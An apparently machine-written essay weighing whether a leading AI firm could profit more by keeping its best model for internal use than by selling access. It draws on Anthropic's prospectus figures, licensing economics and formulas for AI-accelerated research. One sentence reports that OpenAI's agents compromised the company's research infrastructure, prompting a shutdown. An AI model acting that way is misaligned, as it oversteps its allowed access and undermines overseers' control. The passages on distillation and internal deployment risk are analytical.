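# Whether an AI Firm Could Profit from a Capability Lead Through Internal Use Alone

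## The claim and what would count as profit

Frontier AI firms, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. They train each model on huge amounts of text, code and other data, using specialised chips. The resulting program can write software, answer questions and carry out long office or research tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI make most of their money by selling access to their models, either by subscription or through a pay-per-use programming interface (API) that lets customers' own software send requests to the models.

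Some people argue that the firm with the best AI model would earn more by keeping it for internal use than by selling access. Such a firm has a capability lead, meaning its best model is some number of months ahead of anything its rivals have. Selling access can shorten that lead, because rivals can buy the product and train their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. A firm that kept the model inside could use it for its own research, for trading in financial markets or to run new businesses. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines this internal deployment, or internal use, as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Whether it is more profitable than selling access depends first on what the firm would give up.

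### How a frontier firm earns and spends

Anthropic offers the clearest view, because in October 2026 it published an S-1, the prospectus a company must file with the US market regulator before selling shares to the public. It took in $33.24bn in the first nine months of the year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. About 79% of that came from customers who pay by use and 21% from subscriptions, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst's profile of the company. Anthropic charges for usage by the token, a small unit of text, code or image. Opus 5.5, one of its stronger models, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. About 11,900 customers, each paying at least $100,000 over a year, supplied 74% of revenue.

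More than half of the spending goes on compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that a firm needs to train and run models. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware estimates that serving, or running finished models for customers, took at most 27% of the $8.95bn that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Training, research and the firm's own use of its model Claude took at least 66%. Anthropic therefore already uses most of its compute internally, and the new part of the claim is that a firm could do this without the sales that pay for the compute.

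Those sales easily cover serving costs. On the same estimate, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing as well. Research and other costs take up nearly all of the rest. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567m in the third. OpenAI was much further from covering its costs in 2025, with revenue of $13.07bn against costs of $34bn. The OpenAI figures appear in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which cautions that they come from press reports of OpenAI's accounts and not from a public filing.

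The compute bill is also hard to cut. Anthropic has signed purchase and lease agreements worth about $895.4bn, with $69.8bn due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its customers have committed to only about $13.8bn in future contracted revenue, and Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time. Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup the spending, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. A firm in this position that stopped selling access would lose its revenue within months but still owe the payments.

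### Three versions of the claim

People who argue for keeping a model private rarely say how much they would hold back. Under full internal use, the strong version, the firm sells no access to any model. Under partial holding back, it keeps its best model private and sells weaker ones. Under delayed release, it uses each new model privately for some months and then sells it. Full internal use costs the firm all of its sales, whereas delayed release costs it only the extra money customers would have paid for the newest model during the delay.

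Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, makes the claim most bluntly. In a social-media post he wrote that financial markets would be the easiest place to make money fast from a superhuman AI, and that the first lab to build one would almost certainly "keep it quiet for as long as they could". He added, "Beats charging for API access." The quotations come from gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), an AI-generated article and so a weak source, though Nikulina's *Financial markets offer fastest profits for superhuman AI, Ethan Mollick notes* reports the same substance. Although the remark about API access sounds like full internal use, Mollick seems to mean that the lab would hold back only its superhuman model, for as long as the secret lasted. Nothing he wrote requires the lab to withdraw its older models, and suddenly doing so would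 attract attention.

Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, also describe partial holding back, but as a danger. They expect firms to gradually reduce outside release for competitive gain and keep their most advanced systems internal, possibly for as long as they are in use. The gain is a larger lead, since a firm that automates the work of its own AI researchers pulls further ahead. Sam Altman promised OpenAI's investors in 2019 that the firm would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it for a way to earn them a return, which fits any version of the claim.

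AI firms already delay releases, though for reasons other than profiting from internal use. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) cites this delay as a precedent for keeping models internal.

### When private use pays

Mollick describes a gain in money, while Stix and colleagues describe a longer lead, so judging whether private use is profitable requires a common standard. A reasonable standard is that private use must bring in cash, bring in more of it than selling access would have, and do so before the lead or the money runs out.

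Let *L* be the firm's capability lead in months and *R* its cash runway, the number of months it can pay its bills from the money it holds. The time available is *T* = min(*L*, *R*). Let *P* be the cash that private use brings in during *T*, minus the cost of running it. Let *S*, the opportunity cost, be the cash that the forgone sales would have brought in over the same period, minus the cost of making them. The claim holds for a given firm if *P* > 0 and *P* > *S*.

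The condition *P* > 0 is redundant whenever selling makes money, but until recently selling made very little. By Tom's Hardware's estimate, Anthropic kept about 2 cents of each dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing in the first half of 2025, or roughly $23m on revenue of $1.16bn. In the first half of 2026 it kept 66 cents of each dollar, or nearly $10.8bn on revenue of $16.29bn. A lab that had kept its models to itself in early 2025 would have given up almost nothing. Models have presumably become better at earning money through internal use since then, but the amount they would have to earn to beat selling has grown several hundredfold.

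Under this test, a longer lead does not count as profit until the firm turns it into money. This matters because many AI firms say a lead is what they are after. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a business plan built around AI that improves AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. That may well be right, but in the terms of the test it is an argument about *L*. Suppose the firm's models make its AI research several times faster, and its lead grows from six months to twelve. If the firm sells nothing and trades nothing in that time, it earns nothing for twelve months. The test may seem too strict to somebody who expects the winner of the race to take the whole market, since a decisive lead could be worth more than any income along the way, but the firm still has to pay its suppliers in the meantime.

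A higher share price does not count as profit either, and a rising valuation can even add to a firm's reported loss. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7bn, of which $72.4bn reflected a change in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* attributes the loss mainly to the rise in Anthropic's own valuation, which made the notes worth more to the investors who held them. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss to the firm. The operating loss, which excludes such items, was only $693m. Cash flow can differ from the operating result too, because expenses such as pay in shares lower that result without using any cash. Over nine months Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26bn, but its operations brought in $6.6bn of cash.

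A share price reflects what buyers expect a firm to earn later. Fortune (2026) calculated that a $2tn Anthropic would need annual profits of roughly $59bn to $79bn to be valued like the average company in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology firms. A firm can turn a high share price into cash by selling shares. Anthropic raised $81.3bn when it listed in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) and a further $26bn from large companies in a private sale (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*). This money lengthens *R* but adds nothing to *P*, because investors expect to get it back with a return.

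### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier firms, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

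The interviewers also asked a narrower question about whether a developer would release a model that could significantly speed up AI research or keep it internal. Of the twenty people who gave a clear answer, ten expected developers to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave a mixed answer, such as that it would vary by company. The two results are compatible, since a person can expect a drift towards private use without expecting any particular model to stay private. "Internal" in these conversations generally meant withheld from the public and paying customers, but not necessarily from government.

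| What the researcher expected | Reason | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Firms keep the model | Release would help competitors | 12 |
| Firms keep the model | Compute is scarce, and serving customers takes it away from research | 10 |
| Firms keep the model | Release spreads the capability, for example through distillation | 6 |
| Firms release the model | Firms need revenue and investors' money | 10 |
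| Firms release the model | Government would step in | 7 |
| Firms release the model | Business model or culture favours openness | 6 |
| Firms release the model | Customers with expertise in their own fields create more value | 4 |
| Firms release the model | Secrets get out anyway | 3 |

Each number is the count of interviews in which a reason came up, and one person could give several. The most common reason for keeping a model internal concerns the lead and isn't directly about cash. The scarcity of compute is more closely related to profit. One former frontier-lab scientist said that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1,000,000 in AI researchers' salaries, but the firm saves that money only if it would otherwise have hired those people. The deciding comparison is between the value of using the compute internally and what a customer would have paid for it.

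On the other side, a startup founder said that researchers overrate the chances of secrecy, because labs have to raise billions every year and need growing revenue to show investors. A frontier-lab scientist argued that labs know far less than their customers about every field except AI, and so gain more by trading with them. One academic predicted that a lab would train a large model, never release it, and distil it into the cheaper models it sells. The lab would then hold back only part of its capability and still earn revenue, which partly answers the founder's objection.

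The 25 interviews are only limited evidence about profit, because participants were asked what firms would do, and a firm may keep a model internal and lose money by it. The sample was also small and not random. The team invited 182 people, of whom about one in seven agreed to talk. It recruited partly by searching for papers on terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and partly through personal contacts, which favours people who already take the idea seriously. The first author alone devised the categories of reasons, with no second coder to check them, and the team used Claude to sort the transcripts into expected positions. The interviews also took place when Anthropic was on its way to 2025 revenue of about $4.6bn, so participants were comparing private use with a far smaller sales business than today's.

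### The example lab

The example lab is an invented firm that makes the arithmetic easier to follow, since real accounts change every quarter and leave out some of the quantities the test needs, such as the length of the lead. Its figures are made up, but they are realistic in size compared with Anthropic's, which come from Financial Express, Tom's Hardware and Sacra.

| | Example lab (invented) | Anthropic |
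|---|---|---|
| Sales | $40bn a year | $33.2bn in nine months of 2026 |
| Compute bill | $20bn this year, then $40bn, then $60bn | $18.8bn in nine months of 2026 |
| Share of compute that serves customers | Half | At most 27% in the first half of 2026 |
| Other costs | $10bn a year | About $15.7bn in nine months, some of it non-cash |
| Money in hand | $100bn in cash | $131.9bn in cash and short-term investments, before the listing |
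| Capability lead | Six months | Not public |
| Staff | 5,000 | About 5,300 |
| Staff who know the best model | 500 | Not public |

Two of the invented figures favour private use. The example lab uses half of its compute to serve customers, so it would free $10bn worth of capacity a year if it stopped serving them. At Anthropic's share, it would free at most $5.4bn. The example lab's other costs are also lower than Anthropic's, so its cash lasts longer.

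The lab makes a profit of $10bn this year, from sales of $40bn less $20bn for compute and $10bn for everything else. Next year its compute bill alone will be $40bn, equal to this year's sales. If its other costs stay flat, the lab needs an income of $50bn next year and $70bn the year after to break even, whether the money comes from customers or from using the model internally.

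## What selling access earns, and when keeping a model pays more

A lab could use the chips that serve its customers to run its own experiments or trades instead. The sales it would give up, *S* in the test, depend on how much customers pay per dollar of compute used to serve them. To be more profitable, private use has to earn more from the same chips.

### What serving customers earns

Tom's Hardware divides Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 into $2.38bn for serving paying customers, at most $640m for serving free users, and at least $5.93bn for training, research and Anthropic's own use. The $2.38bn comes from Anthropic's prospectus. The other two are the outlet's estimates, because Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and does not publish the split.

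Revenue was $16.29bn, or about $6.84 for each dollar spent on serving compute, compared with $1.14 a year earlier. The figure for 2025 as a whole is $1.67, calculated from estimates that Epoch AI, a research organisation, made from press reports.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Cost of serving customers | Revenue per dollar of serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16bn | $1.02bn | $1.14 |
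| All of 2025 (estimate) | $4.5bn | $2.7bn | $1.67 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29bn | $2.38bn | $6.84 |

Part of this rise comes from a shortage of compute. Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it could not buy much more when demand surged, and it says customers want more than it can supply. With more chips, it would serve more people, probably at lower prices, and earn less per dollar of compute.

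A firm that stopped selling access would free the compute that serves paying customers and would also save on sales, marketing and distribution partners. These took 19% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. The firm could also reuse the compute that serves free users. With both savings counted, private use would have had to earn roughly $4.50 per dollar of freed compute to match selling access.

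Moving all $2.38bn of freed compute to training, research and internal use would have increased the compute available for them by at most 40% and cost Anthropic $16.29bn in revenue. Full internal use would pay off for a firm with Anthropic's accounts only if 40% more compute were worth at least that much in half a year.

The example lab spends $10bn a year on compute to serve customers and earns $40bn from it, so private use must earn about $4 per dollar of that compute to match sales. The $10bn doesn't affect the comparison, because the lab pays for the chips either way. Over its six-month lead, the lab would forgo $20bn of sales, and private use would have to bring in more than that before the lead ended.

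### Why the last dollar earns less than the average

The $4 is an average. A lab that moved only some of its compute to private use would take that compute from the customers who pay least. Suppose the example lab's sales divide as follows.

| Customers | Serving compute | Sales | Sales per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large businesses that pay by use | $5bn | $28bn | $5.60 |
| Subscribers | $3bn | $9bn | $3.00 |
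| Discounted and low-priced use | $2bn | $3bn | $1.50 |

If the lab stops selling only the discounted use, its private projects need to return $1.50 per dollar of compute. If it stops selling to everyone, the last dollar it moves has to earn more than the $5.60 that large businesses pay. Private projects also have diminishing returns, since a lab would fund its best experiments or trades first. To make the most money, a lab would shift compute until the last dollar earned the same in either use, so it would normally do some of both. Using all its compute internally makes the most money only if even the weakest private project earns more per dollar than the best customers do.

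Anthropic's third quarter gives a rough idea of how far the revenue from an extra dollar of compute can fall below the average. Revenue rose by $5.4bn from the second quarter, to $17.0bn, while compute spending rose by about $4.3bn, from about $5.5bn (48% of sales) to about $9.9bn. Each extra dollar of compute therefore came with about $1.25 of extra revenue, compared with an average of $2.08 in the second quarter. These figures cover all compute, including research, so they do not isolate the revenue from one more customer.

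More expensive chips explain much of the drop. Anthropic bought $5.0bn of compute under short-term commitments in the quarter, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as saying that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts also took about $600m off revenue between the two quarters. Short-term capacity is also a poor basis for internal use, because any project that needs new chips has to cover the higher price.

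One strong reason to set the bar above the marginal figure is that small customers grow. According to prospectus figures in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spends about $900, even counting those who left. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 over the same period. A customer who brings in $1.50 per dollar of compute today may bring in far more next year, and a lab that turns that customer away loses the later sales too. The growth may not last, though. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is close to saturation.

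### When an inventor should license

Economists have long studied the same choice for patents and industrial processes. In *Licensing the Market for Technology* (2003), Ashish Arora and Andrea Fosfuri weigh two effects of licensing. The revenue effect is the licence fees the technology's owner earns, and the rent dissipation effect is the profit the owner loses because the licensee now competes with it. Licensing pays when the fees exceed the lost profit.

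Suppose a firm earns 100 when it alone uses its invention. If it licenses the invention to a rival in the same market, the two compete on price and each earns 40 before any fee. If the rival pays nine-tenths of its profit as a fee, the owner gets 36 more, for a total of 76. Even a fee equal to the rival's entire profit would bring the total to only 80, so the owner earns more by not licensing.

Now suppose the licensee works in a market the owner cannot reach, such as a country where the owner has no permit to operate. The licensee earns 60 there and pays a fee of 54. The owner still earns 100 at home, so it earns 154 in total and should sell access.

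A fund that uses an AI lab's model to make the same trades as the lab cuts into the lab's profits, while a hospital that uses it to sort patient records does not. Most of the lab's customers are more like the hospital, because the lab can't do their business itself. David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) explains why. An inventor's profit depends on how easily others can copy the invention and on who owns the complementary assets, such as factories, sales staff and service networks. Teece gives the example of EMI, the British company that developed the CT scanner, which uses X-rays to make images of the inside of the body. EMI entered the American market in 1973 but lacked the training, support and service that hospitals there needed. It lost its lead in that market within six years, and two years later it had left the scanner business.

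AI labs rely on other firms' assets even to sell their models. Anthropic made 48% of its sales in the first half of 2026 through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023, according to Financial Express. Running a bank or a hospital with the model would require far more assets that Anthropic does not own, and the same is true of any subsidiary a lab might set up or buy.

Arora and Fosfuri's most useful result for AI concerns markets where several firms own competing technologies. Suppose labs A and B have equally good models and each earns 40. Each licence adds one competitor. With three competitors each earns 24, and with four each earns 16. Licensees still pay nine-tenths of their profit to the lab that licensed the model to them.

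| | B keeps its model | B licenses |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its model** | A earns 40, B earns 40 | A earns 24, B earns 45.6 |
| **A licenses** | A earns 45.6, B earns 24 | A earns 30.4, B earns 30.4 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by licensing, because B bears part of the loss that A's licence causes. The same holds for B. Both therefore license and earn 30.4 each, although each would have earned 40 if neither had licensed. Such a lab would like the whole industry to keep its models private but loses by being the only one to do so.

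The market for frontier models looks more like one with competing sellers than one with a single owner. Meta and Microsoft develop their own AI models, and both became huge customers of Anthropic. Anthropic would gain little by refusing them if OpenAI would sell them something nearly as good.

### Profits that shrink when shared

People who favour private use point out that in some businesses the profit nearly disappears once a second firm has the same ability. Their usual example is trading. Suppose an asset's price differs by 1% between two exchanges, and traders can exploit the gap on $100m of trades a year. If only one firm spots the gap, it earns $1m a year. If a second firm spots it too, their competition might narrow the gap to 0.5%, leaving each firm $250,000, a quarter of what the first earned alone.

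Selling a trading model to ten funds would be a severe case of rent dissipation, because competition among the funds would shrink the profits from which the lab collects its fees. If the lab alone traded with the model, it would avoid this competition and keep all the profit. Supporters of withholding models usually argue for it only in a few very profitable industries, and expect labs to keep selling their second-best models to everyone else.

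Critics respond by comparing a lab to the owner of a shopping centre, who lets units to shops instead of selling clothes and coffee directly. The owner knows property, the tenants know their trades, and both gain by specialising. Critics argue that a lab's skill is likewise in building models, while its customers are better at running their own businesses. Supporters reply that a landlord gives up little by letting a unit to a coffee shop, because coffee shops make thin profits from a skill that anybody can buy.

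A landlord can ask for a share of a shop's takings, but most AI customers pay by the token, so a fund that makes $1m from an answer pays the same for it as a student who makes nothing. Labs therefore collect much less of the value they create than the nine-tenths in the licensing example. This makes private use more attractive where a lab can do the work itself, although the lab could instead keep its customers and charge them in proportion to results. Where the lab can't do the work itself, it earns more by selling access at a low fee than by withholding it.

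Another objection is that rivals catch up. If open models, which anyone can download and run, match today's best within a year, then everyone will soon be able to do whatever the leading lab does in private. This matters less in trading, because the lab keeps the profits it made during its lead. But a new software company or drug maker takes years to build, so a lead of a few months helps only if the lab uses it to gain something rivals can't quickly copy, such as loyal customers or a regulator's approval.

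Some writers expect the other labs to catch up completely. If AI systems do most AI research and all the labs have similar chips and data, the labs may end up with nearly identical models, and competition may eliminate the profit from selling access. This would reduce *S*, which on its own would favour private use. But it would also reduce the lead *L* to nothing, leaving no lab with an edge to use in private.

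### How selling shortens the lead

Selling access helps rivals catch up faster, because it lets them distil the model. A rival with an account can send the model a large set of tasks, record the answers, including worked solutions and code, and train its own model on them. It never sees the original model's parameters, but it can skip much of the trial and error the first lab needed to get its model to solve those tasks. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost only $200,000 at Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens. The rival still needs a capable model to start from, and it copies ability only on the kinds of task it asks about.

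Nobody outside the labs knows how much distillation goes on. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, which comes to between $1.66bn and $2.33bn over nine months. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* infers that these customers probably include AI labs that train on Claude's answers, but Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, in a Russian trade publication, describes the violations as unauthorised resale and use from countries that Anthropic does not serve, including Russia. The estimate therefore does not measure distillation. Even the amount that copiers pay would be a poor guide to the damage, because the data is so cheap.

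A lab can sell a model and still make it harder to copy. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that detect several kinds of risky requests, including distillation attempts, and send them to the older Opus 4.8, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. A rival whose distillation requests are detected learns only from the weaker model's answers to them.

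Most estimates of how long a lead lasts fall between six months and a year. *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (PitchBook, 2026) puts the half-life of leads on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, at six to 12 months, which would leave 50% to 71% of an advantage after six months. People on both sides of the argument about private use commonly put open models six to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Leads over the nearest closed rivals seem to be shorter. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic fell back against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, partly because users disliked several of its Opus models and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. The example lab's six-month lead is therefore plausible against open models but probably generous against the closest competitor.

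Suppose the example lab's customers would pay a fifth more than they do now for access to its newest model, an extra $8bn a year. If the lab sells the model at once, it collects this premium for six months, until rivals catch up, and earns an extra $4bn. If keeping the model private prevents distillation and stretches the lead to nine months, the lab has longer to earn the same $4bn in some other way. It then needs about $440m a month, instead of the $670m it would need over six months.

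Secrecy lowers the monthly target by a third in this example, but real labs would probably gain less. Rivals also catch up through their own research, published papers and staff who change jobs, and a lab can't stop any of these by closing its API. Holding back its best models makes the lab's own products less competitive. If the lab is six months ahead and sells only models that are six months old, customers can get something equally good elsewhere, and some would leave. The lab would then lose more than the premium.

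The lab would forgo $4bn by delaying release for six months, far less than the $20bn it would forgo over six months of full internal use, so private use would have to earn much less to make up for the loss. But the lab would still be serving customers with its older models, which would free no compute, so the chips for private use would have to come out of its research. If the lab holds back every new model for six months and has a newer one ready each time, customers never get its best model, and it loses the $8bn premium every year, as it would under partial holding back.

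### Long leads, narrow leads and products

In Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz argues that whether a lab should sell access to its best model depends on how far ahead it is. If one or two labs have a long lead, they should sell access at a high markup. If several labs are roughly level, they should sell products built on their models, because competition will drive down the price of the models themselves. If a lab has a narrow lead, as he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic do, it may do best to keep its strongest model off the API and use it to build software that competitors cannot yet match.

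Kantrowitz is describing only partial internal use, since customers would still pay for these products. The lab would sell what the model makes, or a tool with the model inside it, but would stop selling the model for other firms to build into their own products. He concedes that this would probably destroy the labs' API revenue just as they prepare to sell shares to the public.

His advice for a long lead is only partly right. In the licensing example, the sole owner of an invention did best to keep it wherever it could serve the market alone. A lab with a long lead should sell access to hospitals and insurers, whose work it can't do itself, but keep the model from competing traders. A long lead strengthens the case for private use in the few markets the lab can serve itself, since it has more time to earn before rivals catch up. The lab should decide whether to sell access in each market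 by whether it can serve that market itself, instead of applying one policy to the whole model.

Suppose the example lab has a narrow lead of six months and keeps its newest model off the API throughout, losing $4bn in premium. If it needs three months to build a product with the model, it has three months left before rivals have models as good. To recover the $4bn in that time, the product would have to earn at a rate of $16bn a year, or 40% of the lab's current sales. Anthropic released Claude Code, its most successful product, in the first quarter of 2025, and its revenue from all products in the first half of that year was $1.16bn. Even a successful product would be very unlikely to recover the lost premium before rivals caught up.

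The product therefore has to keep earning after rivals catch up, which depends on customers staying. PitchBook thinks they will, because firms that have built a model into their work find it costly to switch, regardless of benchmark results. Recent experience with programming tools suggests otherwise. The Hindustan Times article reports that daily use of Codex, OpenAI's competitor to Claude Code, rose tenfold in the months after early August 2026, and that Meta and Microsoft have been pushing their staff to use in-house alternatives. Some of the growth in Codex may come from new users, so it doesn't prove that people are abandoning Claude Code. But it suggests that a head start in this market creates less customer loyalty than Kantrowitz's rule requires.

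Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea of hoarding the best models in an interview in July 2026. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, according to Big Technology, and he called the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". The statement isn't binding, and a firm secretly planning to hold back would have reason to make it. But it fits OpenAI's commercial interest while several labs offer similar models, since a lab that held back alone would mostly lose customers to the others.

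### Claude Mythos Preview, a sale to a few

The closest real example of a firm partly withholding a model began in April 2026, when Anthropic declined to put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. Nolan (2026) reported in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that it was the first model Anthropic had publicly judged too risky for general release. Anthropic still gave about 50 partner organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers could exploit them.

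Restricting a licence to a few partners keeps much of the advantage of secrecy. Organisations that use a model to secure their own software take no business away from the lab, so it loses little profit to competition from its licensees. Fifty known partners are also much easier to monitor for distillation than thousands of accounts, and they use less compute than the general public would.

The restriction doesn't seem to have hurt sales much. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter, to $11.6bn, although ordinary customers could not buy a Mythos-class model until Fable 5 came out in June. The models already on sale were evidently good enough to bring in the growth. Anthropic might have earned more by selling Mythos to everyone in April, but the quarter is good evidence that a lab can withhold its best model for two months without losing its customers. But two months is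 a short time, and Anthropic's rivals had no clearly better model on sale.

Anthropic gave safety as its reason, and how it has divided access since then supports that. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block risky requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model. Anyone can buy Fable, while Mythos is open only to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A lab that mainly wanted to keep its best abilities for itself would be unlikely to sell the public the same model with a few subjects blocked. The Indian Express adds that Anthropic delayed training another powerful model over security concerns, a sacrifice that suggests those concerns are sincere.

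Scarce compute may have made the decision to restrict the model easier. Anthropic already lacked capacity for the models it was selling, so it gave up less by withholding another. But the shortage alone does not explain the restriction. Anthropic was still short of compute in the third quarter, when it was paying extra for short-term capacity, and by then Fable 5 was on general sale. If capacity had been the only problem, Anthropic could also have charged more or limited each customer's use.

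The evidence on copying is mixed. Anthropic was worried enough about distillation to build protection against it into Fable 5, and a limited release would have delayed any copying by some weeks. But once it had that protection, it started selling most of the model's abilities to the public after about two months. If secrecy had been worth more to Anthropic than the sales, it could have kept citing safety and held back the whole model.

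## Using the model to speed up the firm's own research

A lab that holds a model back can use it to help develop the next one. Stix and colleagues consider AI researchers a lab's scarcest and most valuable labour. They argue that if models could do the researchers' work, a lab might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. They expect that revenue from selling access might then "quickly pale" beside the gains from internal use. They put no figure on those gains, so the argument depends on how much faster the research would go and what a longer lead is worth.

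### From one model to the next

A lab improves its models largely by trial and error. A researcher thinks of a change, such as a new kind of training data, writes code to test it, trains a small model with it and compares the result with the old model. Changes that work go into the next large training run. The lab also has to write tests of the model's performance, build software that runs the idea at full scale and catch bugs during training. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes these steps and warns that a failure at any of them can hold up the rest.

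Models now help with most of this. They write code, monitor training runs, and diagnose crashed experiments. They also produce training data. A strong model attempts a large set of problems, software or another model checks the answers, and the next model trains on the good ones. This distillation within a single firm can transfer a large model's ability to a smaller one that costs less to run. The improved model then does more of the same work for its successor.

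Of the 25 researchers that Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected AI's role in research to grow roughly as follows. First, AI tools make every researcher faster, but people still direct and check the work. Next, AI handles parts of a project by itself while people set the direction. Finally, it runs whole research projects alone. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That would put OpenAI somewhere in the middle stage. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

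The effect on the lead is simple to calculate. Let *s* be the research speed-up, meaning how many times faster the lab's research goes with its models than without them. In *t* months the lab makes *st* months of progress at the old pace, while rivals without such help make *t* months. A lead of *L* months therefore becomes

*L* + (*s* − 1)*t*.

The example lab starts six months ahead. After 12 months at *s* = 1.3, its lead has grown by 3.6 months to 9.6 months. At *s* = 2, the lead grows by 12 months to 18 months over the same period.

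The lab's rivals have AI models too. If they work *r* times faster than they would without AI, the lab gains (*s*/*r* − 1)*t* months instead. With *s* = 1.3 and *r* = 1.2, the example lab gains only one month in a year. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their researchers use AI agents heavily, so the difference in research speed between the nearest competitors is probably much smaller than either firm's own speed-up.

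### What holds the speed-up down

Speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher works at most twice as fast. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has run into it. As Claude writes more code, code review by staff has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

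Chips are another limit, because most ideas need an experiment and faster researchers do not make experiments run any faster. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests a rough formula, which Kwa (2026) uses to convert the speed of researchers into the speed of research:

research speed-up = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45.

If researchers worked ten times as fast with the same chips, research would go only about 3.5 times as fast. To double the pace of research, they would have to work 3.5 times as fast. The exponents are a guess based on limited evidence, and the formula probably overstates the effect of extra labour when labour grows enormously and compute does not.

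Research also gets harder as the easy improvements run out. Kwa says labs' compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies total research effort by about 1.64 a year. Suppose this growth is just enough to keep progress steady, because each step takes more effort than the last. A lab with speed-up *s* then makes 12 × ln(1 + 0.64*s*) / ln 1.64 months of progress in a year. Even if it keeps that speed-up indefinitely, it adds at most 12 × ln *s* / ln 1.64 months to its lead.

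| Research speed-up | Months added in a year if steps stay equally hard | Months added in a year if steps get harder | Most it could ever add if steps get harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.0 | 16.8 |

A fixed speed-up therefore gives the lab a lead that eventually levels off. For the lead to keep growing, the speed-up has to rise, and people who expect runaway progress think it will, since better models should be better at research. Suppose the example lab's speed-up starts at 1.3 and rises by 0.05 for each month of lead it gains. If the steps stay equally hard, the lab adds 4.8 months in the first year, compared with 3.6 at a fixed speed-up, and 13.4 months over two years, compared with 7.2. The main disagreement about AI that improves AI is whether this feedback outpaces the growing difficulty of the steps. In interviews by Field and colleagues, academics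 were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier labs.

Accidents can also interrupt the work. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. At *s* = 1.3, stopping all research for two weeks would reduce the lead the example lab gains in a year from 3.6 months to 2.95. A lab that uses its newest models heavily and with few restrictions should expect some interruptions like these.

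### What the labs have measured

Tests show that AI models can do a growing share of research tasks. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark 15 months later. Anthropic points out that public tests like this can't measure how much AI speeds up research inside a lab.

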